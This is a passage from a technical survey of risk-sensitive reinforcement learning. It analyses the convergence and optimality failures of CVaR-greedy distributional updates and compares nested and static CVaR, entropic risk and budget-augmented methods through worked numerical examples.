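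Keramati and colleagues prove that this shift never increases the Cramér distance between two distributions, since it lowers both curves by the same amount. For a fixed policy, the update therefore still contracts with factor √γ. They also prove that if c is large enough, the estimated CVaR converges, with high probability, to a value no lower than the policy's true CVaR, at every risk level at once. This deliberate inflation is useful for exploration but makes the estimate unsuitable as a safety figure. They recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

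Both theorems are about a fixed policy. The method was meant for an agent that picks its actions by CVaR, but Keramati and colleagues say they know of no convergence results for that case. They also concede in a footnote that the memoryless policy they look for can be suboptimal.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this recipe, computing the CVaR of an agent's safety costs from a network of this kind. Computing CVaR from a learned distribution is sound if the distribution is accurate and belongs to the policy that the agent follows. However, small examples show that drawing the quantile levels unevenly does not always yield policies that maximise the chosen risk measure, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this stronger claim.

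### A choice that never settles

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. "Stop" ends the run and gives a reward of −10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is −10. "Continue" gives a reward of −6.5 with probability 0.3 or 3 with probability 0.7, an average of 0.15, and returns the agent to the same state. If all estimates start at zero, the CVaR-greedy update produces the following scores.

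| Update | Next action used in the update | CVaR of "stop" | CVaR of "continue" | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either (both estimates are 0) | −10 | −6.50 | Continue |
| 2 | Continue | −10 | −12.94 | Stop |
| 3 | Stop | −10 | −9.75 | Continue |
| 4 | Continue | −10 | −13.96 | Stop |
| 5 | Stop | −10 | −9.75 | Continue |

In the third update, "continue" means continuing once and then stopping. If stopping goes wrong, the later loss of 10 counts as 9.9 because of discounting. The possible returns are −16.4 with probability 0.015, −6.9 with probability 0.035, −6.5 with probability 0.285, and 3 with probability 0.665. The worst 5 per cent consists of the first two, so

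CVaR = (0.015 × (−16.4) + 0.035 × (−6.9)) / 0.05 = −9.75

These are exactly the runs in which stopping goes wrong. Delaying the stop reduces their loss by 0.1, and continuing adds 0.15 in reward on average, so continuing first looks 0.25 better than stopping at once.

The fourth update copies that distribution, so "continue" now means continuing twice and then stopping. Two losses in a row happen 9 per cent of the time and produce a return of −12.94 even if stopping goes well. The worst 5 per cent contains returns of −22.74, −13.33, −13.24 and −12.94, with probabilities 0.0045, 0.0105, 0.0105 and 0.0245. Their weighted average is −13.96, so "stop" has the higher score. The fifth update repeats the third, and the two scores for "continue" alternate forever.

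Starting from different estimates doesn't prevent the cycle. As long as the agent prefers "continue", the update is the ordinary one for the fixed policy "always continue", so its estimate approaches that policy's true return distribution. The mean return is 0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15. Each reward has a variance of 18.95, so the return has a variance of 18.95/(1 − 0.99²), or about 952, and a standard deviation of about 31. In a normal distribution, the worst 5 per cent average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a CVaR of about −49. The estimated CVaR of "continue" must therefore eventually fall below that of "stop", and then the cycle begins. For the same reason, the update has no fixed point.

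The oscillations in the previous section came from actions with equal averages, so they did no harm to an agent whose only objective was a high average. Here the actions never tie. "Continue" is ahead by 0.25 at some updates and behind by 3.96 at others, so a tie-breaking rule would not stop the cycle, and slightly different rewards would produce the same one. Each update also changes the agent's behaviour in a way that matters for its own objective.

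If training ends after the fourth update, the agent stops at once, and the reported CVaR of −10 is correct. If training ends one update later, "continue" has the higher value in the table. The agent continues, returns to the same state, uses the same table and continues again, for ever. The program reports −9.75 for this policy, whose static CVaR is about −49, so the evaluation gap is 39. The reported figure would be correct if the agent continued once and then stopped.

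Many learning programs move each estimate only a small part of the way toward its new target at each update, which would make this fault harder to see. The score for "continue" would fall whenever "continue" was ahead and rise whenever "stop" was ahead, so it would hover near −10, where the actions tie. To stay there, "continue" would have to be ahead in roughly one update in fifty. A plot of the agent's value would look flat, even though the policy's CVaR kept switching between −10 and −49.

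### Greedy steps that make the policy worse

Policy iteration evaluates the current policy completely, takes one greedy step to get a new policy, and repeats. For average return, the greedy step can never make the policy worse in any state. Suppose the agent takes the new policy's action once and then returns to the old policy. Its average return cannot fall, because the greedy step picks the action that maximizes this return. If the agent also takes the new action at the second step, the average return from every possible second state is at least as high as before, so the average from the start is too. Repeating this argument for later steps replaces the old policy entirely without lowering the average return.

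With CVaR, only the first step of the argument works. Raising the CVaR of what follows the second state need not raise the CVaR of the whole run. In the stop-or-continue problem, the policy "always stop" has a CVaR of −10, and the greedy step switches to "continue" because continuing once gives −9.75. But the new policy continues every time:

| Plan | Static CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | −10 |
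| Continue once, then stop | −9.75 |
| Continue twice, then stop | −13.96 |
| Continue three times, then stop | −17.17 |
| Always continue | about −49 |

A single "improvement" has left the agent 39 worse off. The next greedy step compares −49 with −10 and returns to "always stop", so policy iteration also cycles. Every evaluation is exact, so more data or a larger network would not remove the cycle.

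The starting policy can even be the best one. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods guarantee neither the best policy nor an improvement. In its main example, the agent makes the same choice twice, and then the run ends. Each time, it can gamble, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, or accept a guaranteed −5. There is no discounting, and α = 0.1.

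The best policy is to gamble both times. The return is then 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01, so

CVaR = (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79

(The main table in the paper prints 7.9, which is the sum before the division by 0.1. The appendix gives 79 for the same distribution.)

In a greedy step from this policy, the agent evaluates the second choice on its own. The gamble there has a CVaR of −10, so the agent switches to the certain −5. Its return is now 95 or −15, and its CVaR has fallen from 79 to −15. In the next greedy step, the agent switches its first action too, because that gives a certain total of −10 instead of a CVaR of −15. It now accepts −5 twice, for a CVaR of −10, and no further greedy step changes its policy.

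### Settling on the wrong policy

The CVaR-greedy update reaches the same result directly. Its first pass takes −5 at the second choice, which is right by the update's own criterion. Its second pass does the same for the first choice, and later passes change nothing. The agent gives up a return of at least 90 in 99 per cent of runs to avoid a 1 per cent chance of −20. A cautious agent should not do this, because the gambling policy is better by 89 on the agent's own measure of risk.

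The loss can grow without limit. If the agent faces the same choice ten times instead of twice, the update still leads it to take −5 every time, for a guaranteed total of −50. Gambling all ten times has a static CVaR of about 687 at the same α.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the update converges, but not to the best policy, though they write that it "diverges". In any problem that ends after a fixed number of steps, the estimates for the last choice are final after one update, those for the choice before it after two, and so on. As long as the program breaks ties consistently, all the estimates are final after as many updates as there are steps.

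The estimates converge even in the stop-or-continue problem if the agent has a deadline and the table has a separate entry for each number of chances to continue. With one chance left, continuing must be followed by stopping, so it scores −9.75 and the agent continues. With two chances left, continuing would be followed by another "continue", so it scores −13.96 and the agent stops. With three, continuing scores −9.75 again. The cycle that occurred during training now occurs in the policy, which continues when an odd number of chances remain and stops when an even number remain.

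Zhou and colleagues state more carefully in their Theorem 3.2 that repeated use of the update does not solve the static problem, and that its risk estimates need not converge to those of the best policy unless the risk measure is essentially the average. The result covers distortion risk measures such as CVaR, which reweight the quantiles of the return, but not entropic risk. Zhou and colleagues assume that each action leads to one known next state, so all the randomness is in the rewards.

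The proof changes the certain payment in the example from −5 to −10, so the two actions at the second choice tie with a CVaR of −10 each. The first gamble's CVaR is then 79 if the update copies the gamble at the second choice, and −20 if it copies the certain payment. Two identical sets of estimates can therefore end up 99 apart after one update, so the update is not a contraction.

A fixed rule for breaking ties would not restore the contraction, because a tiny difference in the estimates can still switch the choice, as it can with averages. If the certain payment's value is −9.99 in one set of estimates and −10.01 in another, the update copies the certain payment in the first case and the gamble in the second. The resulting CVaRs are −19.99 and 79, so one update turns a difference of 0.02 into one of about 99.

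Lim and Malik's Proposition 1 shows that the update is not, in general, optimal for either static or nested CVaR. Nested CVaR applies the risk measure at every step, and the update resembles it in working backward one step at a time. The proof uses two problems, illustrated here with α = 0.1.

In one problem, the agent chooses at the start between a sure reward of 0.01 and a two-stage lottery. The first stage gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to the second, which gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The total is 0 with probability only 0.04, so the lottery's CVaR, the mean of its worst tenth of outcomes, is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, and the CVaR-greedy update chooses the lottery. Under nested CVaR, the second stage is worth 0 because its worst tenth contains only zeros. The worst tenth of the first stage consists entirely of runs that reach the second, so the whole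 lottery is also worth 0 and the sure 0.01 is better.

In the other problem, the run has a 0.8 probability of ending with a reward of 1. Otherwise the agent reaches a state where it chooses between a certain reward of 0.01 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's CVaR is 0, so the update selects the certain 0.01, and the CVaR of the whole run is 0.01. If the agent took the gamble, the run would return 0 with probability 0.04 and 1 otherwise, for a static CVaR of 0.6.

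So the update misses the nested optimum in one problem and the static optimum in the other. A coin flip at the start that leads to one problem or the other combines the two failures:

| | CVaR-greedy policy | Best policy for that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR of the combined problem | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| Nested CVaR of the combined problem | 0 | 0.01 |

The best policies here need no memory. The best policy in Zhou and colleagues' example always gambles, so it needs no memory either. The update therefore fails even when a memoryless policy would be good enough.

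*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) cites this result and adds that using a fixed risk measure at each step often makes policies too conservative. The agent that pays 5 twice is too conservative in this way. But the agent in the stop-or-continue problem is not cautious enough, since it may go on gambling forever when it could have stopped. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the update's errors always make the agent too cautious, or correct for them by choosing a larger α.

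### The common cause

The update compares actions only by their possible future reward, ignoring the reward the agent has already collected. Gagne and Dayan's example shows the same time inconsistency. If the agent loses 10 on the first gamble in Zhou and colleagues' problem, it is already in the worst tenth of runs and should choose by the plain average, which is 89 for the second gamble. If it wins 100 instead, the CVaR of the policy is 79 whichever action it takes next. In both cases, the update evaluates the second gamble by the CVaR of that gamble alone, which is −10.

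The update also scores each action as if the agent's later choices served its present goal. It uses the return distribution of the action that looks best in the next state. This is correct for average return, because the continuation with the highest average also gives the highest average for the whole run. With CVaR, the later action is chosen to improve the worst outcomes from the next state on, which is a different goal from improving the worst outcomes of the whole run.

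In the stop-or-continue problem, the agent always plans to continue once more and then stop. When the time comes to stop, it is in the same state and makes the same calculation, so it postpones stopping again. A stationary policy that continues at random about 2 per cent of the time could give the two actions equal value, but a greedy step cannot produce that policy because it always picks a single action.

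CVaR violates what economists call the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. In Zhou and colleagues' example, at α = 0.1, the certain −5 is better than the gamble, whose CVaR is −10. But if the agent faces this choice only with probability 0.1 and otherwise receives 100, the overall CVaR is −5 with the certain −5 and (0.01 × (−10) + 0.09 × 100)/0.1 = 89 with the gamble, so the preference reverses.

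In the paper that introduced the recipe, Dabney and colleagues note that people often violate this axiom, and that the economist Menahem Yaari replaced it in 1987 with one about combining the values of outcomes instead of mixing their probabilities. Yaari's theory leads to the family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Dropping independence is reasonable when describing what people prefer. But a Bellman update mixes the return distributions of different next states, so the best choice in each state must remain best after the mixing.

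Ávila Pires and colleagues state this precisely as a condition they call indifference to mixtures. An objective satisfies it if, whenever one set of return distributions is at least as good as another in every state, it remains at least as good however the states are mixed. They prove that for any objective without this property, there is a decision process in which the greedy policy is suboptimal even when it is computed from an optimal policy's estimates. Zhou and colleagues' example is such a case, since one greedy step from the correct estimates for the best policy lowered CVaR from 79 to −15.

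CVaR meets the other two conditions that their convergence theorems need in the discounted case, so the mixing is the only obstacle. The first condition is that multiplying all returns by γ must not change which of two distributions is better, which holds because CVaR is multiplied by γ too. The second is that a small change in W₁ must cause at most a proportional change in the objective, which the bound W₁/α in the previous section guarantees.

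Even when a program learns the full return distribution, choosing each action by the CVaR of future reward may not give the policy with the best CVaR. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They prove that the average and exponential utility are the only objectives that dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step, can optimise exactly in every such problem. Distributional methods can evaluate many other quantities for a given policy, including CVaR, with an error that shrinks as the program stores more quantiles, but they do not add to the objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly.

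This result applies when the table has one entry per original state. A program can still optimise static CVaR if it adds to the state the information required for the later choice, such as the reward collected so far. Muni and colleagues prove that an update of this kind converges. The alternative is to keep the original states and replace static CVaR with an objective that the later choices can share.

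## Applying the risk measure at every step

Nested CVaR keeps the original states and changes the objective. The update that searches for the best policy computes a single number for each state and action:

D(s,a) ← CVaR[ R + γ · max over a′ of D(s′,a′) ]

where the CVaR covers both the random reward R and the random next state s′. Ruszczyński introduced this kind of objective in 2010, and Lim and Malik use a slightly different version of his definition. The update always converges, but its limit can be far from the static CVaR of the whole run, in either direction.

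### Why the update converges

The proof needs only two properties of the risk measure, and CVaR has both. Monotonicity means that if one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its risk value is at least as high too. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk value.

Suppose two tables D₁ and D₂ differ by at most d in any entry. Their maxima over actions then differ by at most d in every next state. So whichever reward and next state occur, the outcome computed from D₁ is at most the outcome computed from D₂ plus γd. Because CVaR is monotone and translation invariant, the CVaR of the outcomes from D₁ is at most γd above the CVaR of the outcomes from D₂. Swapping the tables gives the same bound in the other direction, so the updated tables differ by at most γd, and the update is a contraction with factor γ.

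For a fixed policy, we replace the maximum with the entry for the policy's own action and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. The proof therefore covers greedy choice too, under which the distributional updates of the last two sections are not guaranteed to converge. Near a tie between actions, the CVaR-greedy update can replace one return distribution with a very different one. The nested update copies only the chosen action's score, and tied actions have equal scores, so either choice gives the same result. In the stop-or-continue problem, the nested update settles on "stop" with a value of −10.

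Monotonicity also fixes policy iteration. A greedy step never lowers any state's score, and raising the scores of later states cannot lower those of earlier ones. Under the nested measure, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one in every state.

The same proof works for other risk measures with these two properties. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, write that there appears to be a consensus that any risk measure must have both. Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, build a general theory on them, adding only the convention that a guaranteed outcome of 0 has a risk value of 0. Their theory allows a different attitude to risk in each state, because they wanted to model people who are cautious in some situations and seek risk in others. Kopa and Šmíd (2022), in *Contractivity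 of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon*, give a short proof for coherent risk measures, a narrower class that includes CVaR. They also show that after n updates the error is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the size of the first change, just as for average return.

Some natural-looking measures do not qualify, such as the average minus the variance. With γ = 0.9, no immediate reward and two equally likely next states, a table with 0 for both states gives a score of 0. A table with 0 and 10 gives discounted values of 0 and 9, so the score is 4.5 − 20.25 = −15.75. The update has widened the gap between the tables from 10 to 15.75. Raising the estimate for one next state has also lowered the score, which monotonicity rules out.

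VaR does have both properties, so nested VaR converges too, but the value it converges to may still be useless. Suppose each of ten steps loses 1 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, the VaR of every step is 0, so the nested VaR of the whole run is 0. Yet 34 per cent of runs lose something, and the static VaR is −2.

### What the nested value measures

Nested CVaR has a similar problem. Suppose each of ten steps gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.05 and no discounting. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes at the last step all have a reward of −1, so its CVaR is −1. Each earlier step adds another −1 for the same reason, so the nested CVaR at the start is −10.

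The static CVaR is much milder, at −2.25. It is the average over the worst 5 per cent of runs, which consist of all runs with three or more losses (total probability 0.0115) and enough runs with two losses to make up the rest. About one run in ten trillion loses at all ten steps.

Each application of CVaR at α = 0.05 can multiply the weight of an outcome by up to 20, so ten applications can multiply it by up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The gap between nested and static CVaR grows with the length of the run. Over a hundred such steps, the nested CVaR is −100 and the static CVaR is about −9.9. An engineer could try to compensate with a larger α at each step, but the right value depends on the number of steps. It is about 0.22 for ten and 0.50 for a hundred.

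If the nested value were always too low, it would at least be a safe bound. It is not. Suppose the agent reaches state A or state B with equal probability. State A loses 10 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.02 × (−10) / 0.05 = −4. State B always loses 3. The worst 5 per cent of these two values are all −4, so the nested CVaR at the start is −4. But over whole runs, the agent loses 10 with probability 0.01 and 3 with probability 0.5, so

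static CVaR = (0.01 × (−10) + 0.04 × (−3)) / 0.05 = −4.4

When the nested calculation evaluates state A, harmless outcomes make up three fifths of the tail, because A has too few losses to fill it. In the tail of the whole run, losses from state B replace those harmless outcomes.

The error can be larger. Suppose state A occurs 90 per cent of the time and loses 150 with probability 0.001, while state B still loses 3. Both states have a CVaR of −3, so the nested CVaR is −3. Removing the possibility of losing 150 would leave the nested CVaR at −3 but change the static CVaR from −5.65 to −3.

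| Problem, at α = 0.05 | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each losing 1 with probability 0.05 | −10 | −2.25 |
| A (50%) loses 10 with probability 0.02; B (50%) loses 3 | −4 | −4.4 |
| A (90%) loses 150 with probability 0.001; B (10%) loses 3 | −3 | −5.65 |

If a safety rule required a static CVaR above −5, an engineer who checked the nested value instead would wrongly reject the first system and wrongly approve the third.

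These errors also affect which policy the agent chooses. In the second problem, an agent that could give up 4.2 to avoid the risk would do so under static CVaR but not under nested CVaR. Lim and Malik give one small decision process for each direction of error. Their pessimistic example is the two-stage lottery from the previous section, which has a static CVaR of 0.6 and a nested CVaR of 0. They call nested CVaR "hard to interpret" and suggest that static CVaR may be preferable in such cases.

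### The case for nested risk

The main argument for nested risk is that it makes plans consistent. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent at B prefers the sure 0 to the gamble, and it already assumes that choice when it evaluates B from A, so it never has to abandon a plan. According to Bäuerle and Glauner, earlier work had shown that a risk measure is time-consistent only if it applies a static measure repeatedly, so consistency requires a nested measure of some kind.

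Because the plan is consistent, a single memoryless policy is optimal from every state, so the program needs no record of past rewards. But a consistent plan may still be poor by the static measure, as in Gagne and Dayan's example.

Nested CVaR also has an exact interpretation as the average return when an adversary chooses the worst permitted probabilities at every step, though this does not describe the tail of the return. The CVaR of a random outcome is the lowest average an adversary can produce by multiplying each probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. Other coherent measures correspond to other sets of permitted changes. Bäuerle and Glauner use this to connect nested risk with distributionally robust decision processes, where the agent maximises its average return against such an adversary.

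The numbers above follow because, at α = 0.05, the adversary can raise a probability up to 20-fold. In the ten-step problem, it makes every loss certain, for a total of −10. In the second problem, it sends the agent to state A for certain and raises the chance of losing 10 from 0.02 to 0.4, for an average of −4.

Nested CVaR measures how low the average return could fall if the transition probabilities were wrong by a factor of up to 20 at every step. An engineer who trains an agent in an unreliable simulator may want to know this. Calling nested CVaR "hard to interpret" therefore seems too harsh in general, but the criticism is fair if someone reads the number as the average return of the worst 5 per cent of runs.

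### Entropic risk without discounting

For entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], the nested and static values are the same if there is no discounting. The reason is that an exponential turns sums into products:

exp(β(r + Y)) = exp(βr) · exp(βY)

Here r is the immediate reward and Y is the return from the next state on. The average of exp(βY) over all runs is the weighted average of its averages in the different branches, and each branch's average can be recovered from its entropic value. Summarising a branch by its entropic value therefore loses nothing needed to compute the value of the whole run, whereas summarising it by its CVaR does. In the ten-step problem with β = −1, each step has an entropic value of −0.082, and the whole run has a value of −0.82 whether the program applies the measure once to the total return or at each of the ten steps.

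Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, discuss this as the tower property, which means that taking the risk of each branch and then the risk of those values gives the risk of the whole return. They also show that a weaker condition, the independence axiom, is enough for planning backwards from the last step. CVaR violates this axiom. In problems with a fixed number of steps, a distributional program that picks each action by the entropic value of future return finds the best policy. This program is the CVaR-greedy update with a different risk measure, so the failures in the previous section came from CVaR, not from copying distributions.

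Strong caution is expensive to learn, however. Liang and Luo bound the regret of their algorithms, which is the total value that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains the factor

(exp(|β|H) − 1) / |β|

At H = 100, this is about 172 for β = −0.01 and about 220,000 for β = −0.1. For positive β, they prove that every algorithm's regret grows exponentially with βH, though with a smaller exponent. They recommend keeping |β| near 1/H, which removes the exponential growth but limits how cautious the agent can be over long runs.

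### Discounting makes the caution fade

With discounting, the decomposition changes. If the next state's return Y is multiplied by γ, then

(1/β) log E[exp(βγY)] = γ · (1/(γβ)) log E[exp(γβY)]

The right-hand side is γ times the entropic value of Y at the parameter γβ, not β. Computing a value at β therefore requires the next state's value at γβ, the following state's value at γ²β, and so on without end. At γ = 0.9, a β of −1 shrinks to −0.35 after ten steps.

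As a result, the best action in a state can depend on the time. Suppose an agent with β = −1 and γ = 0.9 chooses at every step between a sure reward of 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 4. At β = −1, the coin flip is worth 0.68, so the agent should take the sure 1. After five steps, β has shrunk to −0.59 and the coin flip is worth 1.02. The best plan is therefore to take the sure 1 five times and flip the coin from then on. The best action switches because discounting makes later gambles smaller when valued from the start, and an agent with exponential utility is less averse to small gambles. The agent can plan the switch from the start, so it isn't changing its mind.

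*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on such problems. Jaquette proved in 1976 that some optimal policy eventually stops changing, but the number of steps this takes is usually unknown. Other methods set a cut-off, use the best risk-neutral policy after it, and work backwards from the cut-off to find the policy for earlier steps. This leaves out any caution that should remain after the cut-off.

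### Keeping β fixed

In 1975, Porteus proposed a simpler equation that keeps the same β at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βγV(s′))] }

Entropic risk is monotone and translation invariant, so the proof at the start of this section applies, and the update is a contraction with factor γ. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove this for negative and positive β, in a version that writes γ outside the logarithm, and show that policy iteration converges to the best value. They also warn of a sign error that can occur because many programs store β times the value. When β is negative, the action with the highest stored number is the worst one.

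The equation has a memoryless solution because it optimises a different objective, nested entropic risk. In the coin-flip problem, an agent optimising this objective always takes the sure 1, and that policy has an entropic value of 10. The best plan has a value of 12.6, and even the memoryless policy "always flip" has 11.8.

For a risk-averse agent, Thoppe and colleagues prove that the fixed-β value of a memoryless policy is never higher than the true entropic value of its discounted return. This is because a fixed β applies full caution to later rewards, even though discounting has already made them smaller. For "always flip", the fixed-β value is 6.75. Unlike nested CVaR, the fixed-β value can serve as a safe lower bound, as long as entropic risk is the measure that matters.

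The policy with the highest lower bound may still be a bad choice. In Thoppe and colleagues' counterexample, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, with β = −1. Action a gives no immediate reward, then a reward of 4 with probability ½. Action b gives an immediate reward of ½, then 4 with probability ¼. Over one round with full caution, b is worth about 0.78 and a about 0.68, and b is optimal under the fixed-β equation for every discount factor. But a has the higher average reward, 2 against 1.5, and becomes the better action as the caution fades. At γ = 0.99, always choosing a has an entropic value about 8 higher than always choosing b, and the difference grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

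In other problems the two objectives nearly agree. Thoppe and colleagues show that if rewards are never negative and every policy eventually reaches a final state, the difference between the two optimal values shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. This makes sense because when γ is close to 1, the run ends before discounting has changed β much. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap is at most proportional to |β| when β is small. So the fixed-β equation is most reliable for tasks that end and for mild caution.

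It is difficult to judge from β alone whether risk aversion is mild, because β's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. In another of Thoppe and colleagues' examples, with γ = 0.9 and β = −0.11, a safe action gives 0 and leaves the agent in the same state. A risky action gives 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of trapping the agent in a state that gives −10 at every step for ever. The risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.92 and takes it. The fixed-β value of the same action is −47.6. For comparison, taking the risk once and then playing safe has a CVaR of −17 at α = 0.05. If the engineer measured the same rewards in units ten times smaller, β would have to shrink tenfold to keep the policy the same, while α would not change.

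### Learning the value from samples

So far the program has known all the probabilities. An agent that learns from experience usually sees only one next state at a time, which causes a problem for every nested measure. The entropic value of a single outcome is the outcome itself, because the logarithm cancels the exponential. The CVaR of a single outcome is also the outcome itself. If the program applies the measure to each sample and averages the results, it therefore learns the ordinary average, without any caution. For example, if the next state is worth 0 or −10 with equal probability, the entropic value at β = −1 is −9.3, but this procedure gives −5.

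Thoppe and colleagues offer two solutions. One algorithm keeps a second table that estimates the average inside the logarithm. It updates this table in larger steps than it uses for the values, so the average is nearly correct whenever it takes the logarithm. The other algorithm stores x = exp(βQ) instead of the value Q. The average is then the last operation in the update, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate and one table is enough.

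The second algorithm needs less computation but is harder to analyse. Its update is a contraction if the distance between two tables is measured as the largest difference between the logarithms of their entries. But the algorithm adds its corrections to x itself, so the contraction does not directly apply. Thoppe and colleagues bound the estimates between two multiples of the solution and show that both multiples approach 1. They prove that both algorithms converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

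### Endless runs without discounting

Setting the discount factor γ to 1 would make entropic risk exact again, but in a run that never ends, the update would no longer be a contraction. Adding 5 to every estimate would add 5 to every updated estimate, so two tables of estimates that differ by a constant would never get closer. The values may also grow without limit, as they do under the update V ← 1 + V.

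Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, look for the long-run entropic value per step instead of the total. In terms of w = exp(βV), the update for a fixed policy becomes

w(s) ← exp(βr(s)) · Σ P(s′|s) w(s′)

This multiplies w by a matrix. We then look for a table that the matrix only scales, multiplying every entry by the same factor λ. Such a table is an eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. The value per step is (log λ)/β.

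Power iteration finds both by applying the update repeatedly and rescaling the table each time. Suppose there is a good state with a reward of 0 and a bad state with a reward of −1, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.9, and β = −1. Both entries start at 1. Without rescaling, the bad state's entry grows to 2.7, 6.9, 17.3 and 42.7, and continues to grow without limit. But its ratio to the good state's entry, which is 2.7, 5.9, 9.9 and 12.9 after the same updates, converges to 15.6. The growth per update settles at λ = 2.46, which gives an entropic value of −0.90 per step. This is lower than the average reward of −0.5 per step because the agent can spend long spells in the bad state.

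Mirza and colleagues prove convergence using Hilbert's projective metric, which measures the distance between two tables regardless of their overall scale. They take the logarithm of the ratio between the tables in each state and subtract the smallest result from the largest. In the two-state example, every update reduces this distance by at least a fifth. If some transitions are impossible, it may take several updates to reduce the distance.

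With sampled data, each update also has some error. Mirza and colleagues show that averaging enough samples between rescalings keeps these errors small, and that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². This holds both for evaluating a fixed policy and for finding the best one. The constants may be very large, though. When the program is searching for the best policy, their bound on the number of updates before the distance shrinks can grow exponentially with the number of states.

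A more serious limitation for safety is that the analysis assumes that under every memoryless policy the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A permanent catastrophe, like the trap in Thoppe and colleagues' example, breaks this assumption, so the guarantee covers only harms from which the agent can recover.

### Keeping only the next step's randomness

Achab, Alami and colleagues (2023), in *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, regain convergence by a different change of objective. Their method still learns a distribution for every state and action, but this distribution includes only the randomness of the next transition. Everything after that enters as an average:

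Z(s,a) ← R + γ · max over a′ of E[Z(s′,a′)]

The averages follow the ordinary Bellman update, so they converge. The distributions then converge too, because each depends only on the next transition and those averages. Ties between actions don't prevent this, since tied actions pass back the same average. Achab and colleagues prove convergence for learning from samples, both for a fixed policy and for the greedy version. In their test on a small problem with infinitely many optimal policies, the one-step method converged, while the ordinary categorical method was unstable.

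However, the one-step distribution leaves out most of the risk. Suppose a state always leads to the lottery from the first section, which has an average of 7 and a CVaR of −40 at α = 0.05. Without discounting, the one-step distribution for that state puts all its probability on 7, so its CVaR is also 7. The danger appears in the estimate only when the agent reaches the lottery, and by then the agent may no longer be able to avoid it.

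## Tracking the reward collected so far

A program can keep static CVaR as its objective, instead of switching to nested CVaR, and add the reward collected so far to the state. Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) that this turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with more states. Their solution is exact, but a program that computes it by repeated updates can still converge to a useless answer if it starts from the wrong estimates.

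### A threshold and a running budget

The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the largest value of s − E[(s − Z)₊]/α over all thresholds s. To find the best policy, we also maximise over policies, and we can do the two maximisations in either order. The program can therefore fix a threshold, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall below it, and then compare the results across thresholds.

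Once the threshold is fixed, the agent only needs to know how far it still is from reaching it. Muni and colleagues write this as a budget z, which starts at −s. After each reward r, the budget becomes

z′ = (r + z)/γ

The reward reduces the amount still needed. Dividing the remainder by γ expresses it in terms of next-step rewards, which contribute less to the total.

We can illustrate the update with the two-step problem from the first section, adding discounting with γ = ½. The first step gives 0 or 3 with equal chance. In state C, the agent then chooses between a sure 2 and a coin flip for 0 or 8. Discounted to the start, these second-step rewards are worth 1, 0 and 4, so the possible returns are the same as before. With a threshold of 4, the budget starts at −4.

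| First reward | Budget at C | Expected shortfall with the sure 2 | Expected shortfall with the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 − 4)/½ = −8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | (3 − 4)/½ = −2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent flips the coin if the first reward was 0 and takes the sure 2 if it was 3. Its expected shortfall at C is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. The average is 2, which is discounted to 1 at the start. At α = 0.75, the CVaR is therefore 4 − 1/0.75 = 2.67, the same as for the best of the four plans in the first section.

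The budget also keeps the agent's plans consistent. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the best threshold is 1. An agent that reaches B with a budget of −1 expects a shortfall of 0.3 if it gambles and 1 if it takes a guaranteed 0. It gambles, as planned, because it still measures its results against the original threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

Lim and Malik describe an iterative search for the threshold. The program finds the best policy for the current threshold, sets the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return, and repeats until nothing changes.

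This procedure can stop at the wrong policy. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −1 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. If the threshold starts at 0, the sure 0 has no shortfall and the gamble has a small one, so the program picks the sure 0. The median of that return is 0, so the threshold stays at 0. The procedure stops with a CVaR of 0, although the gamble's CVaR is 7.8.

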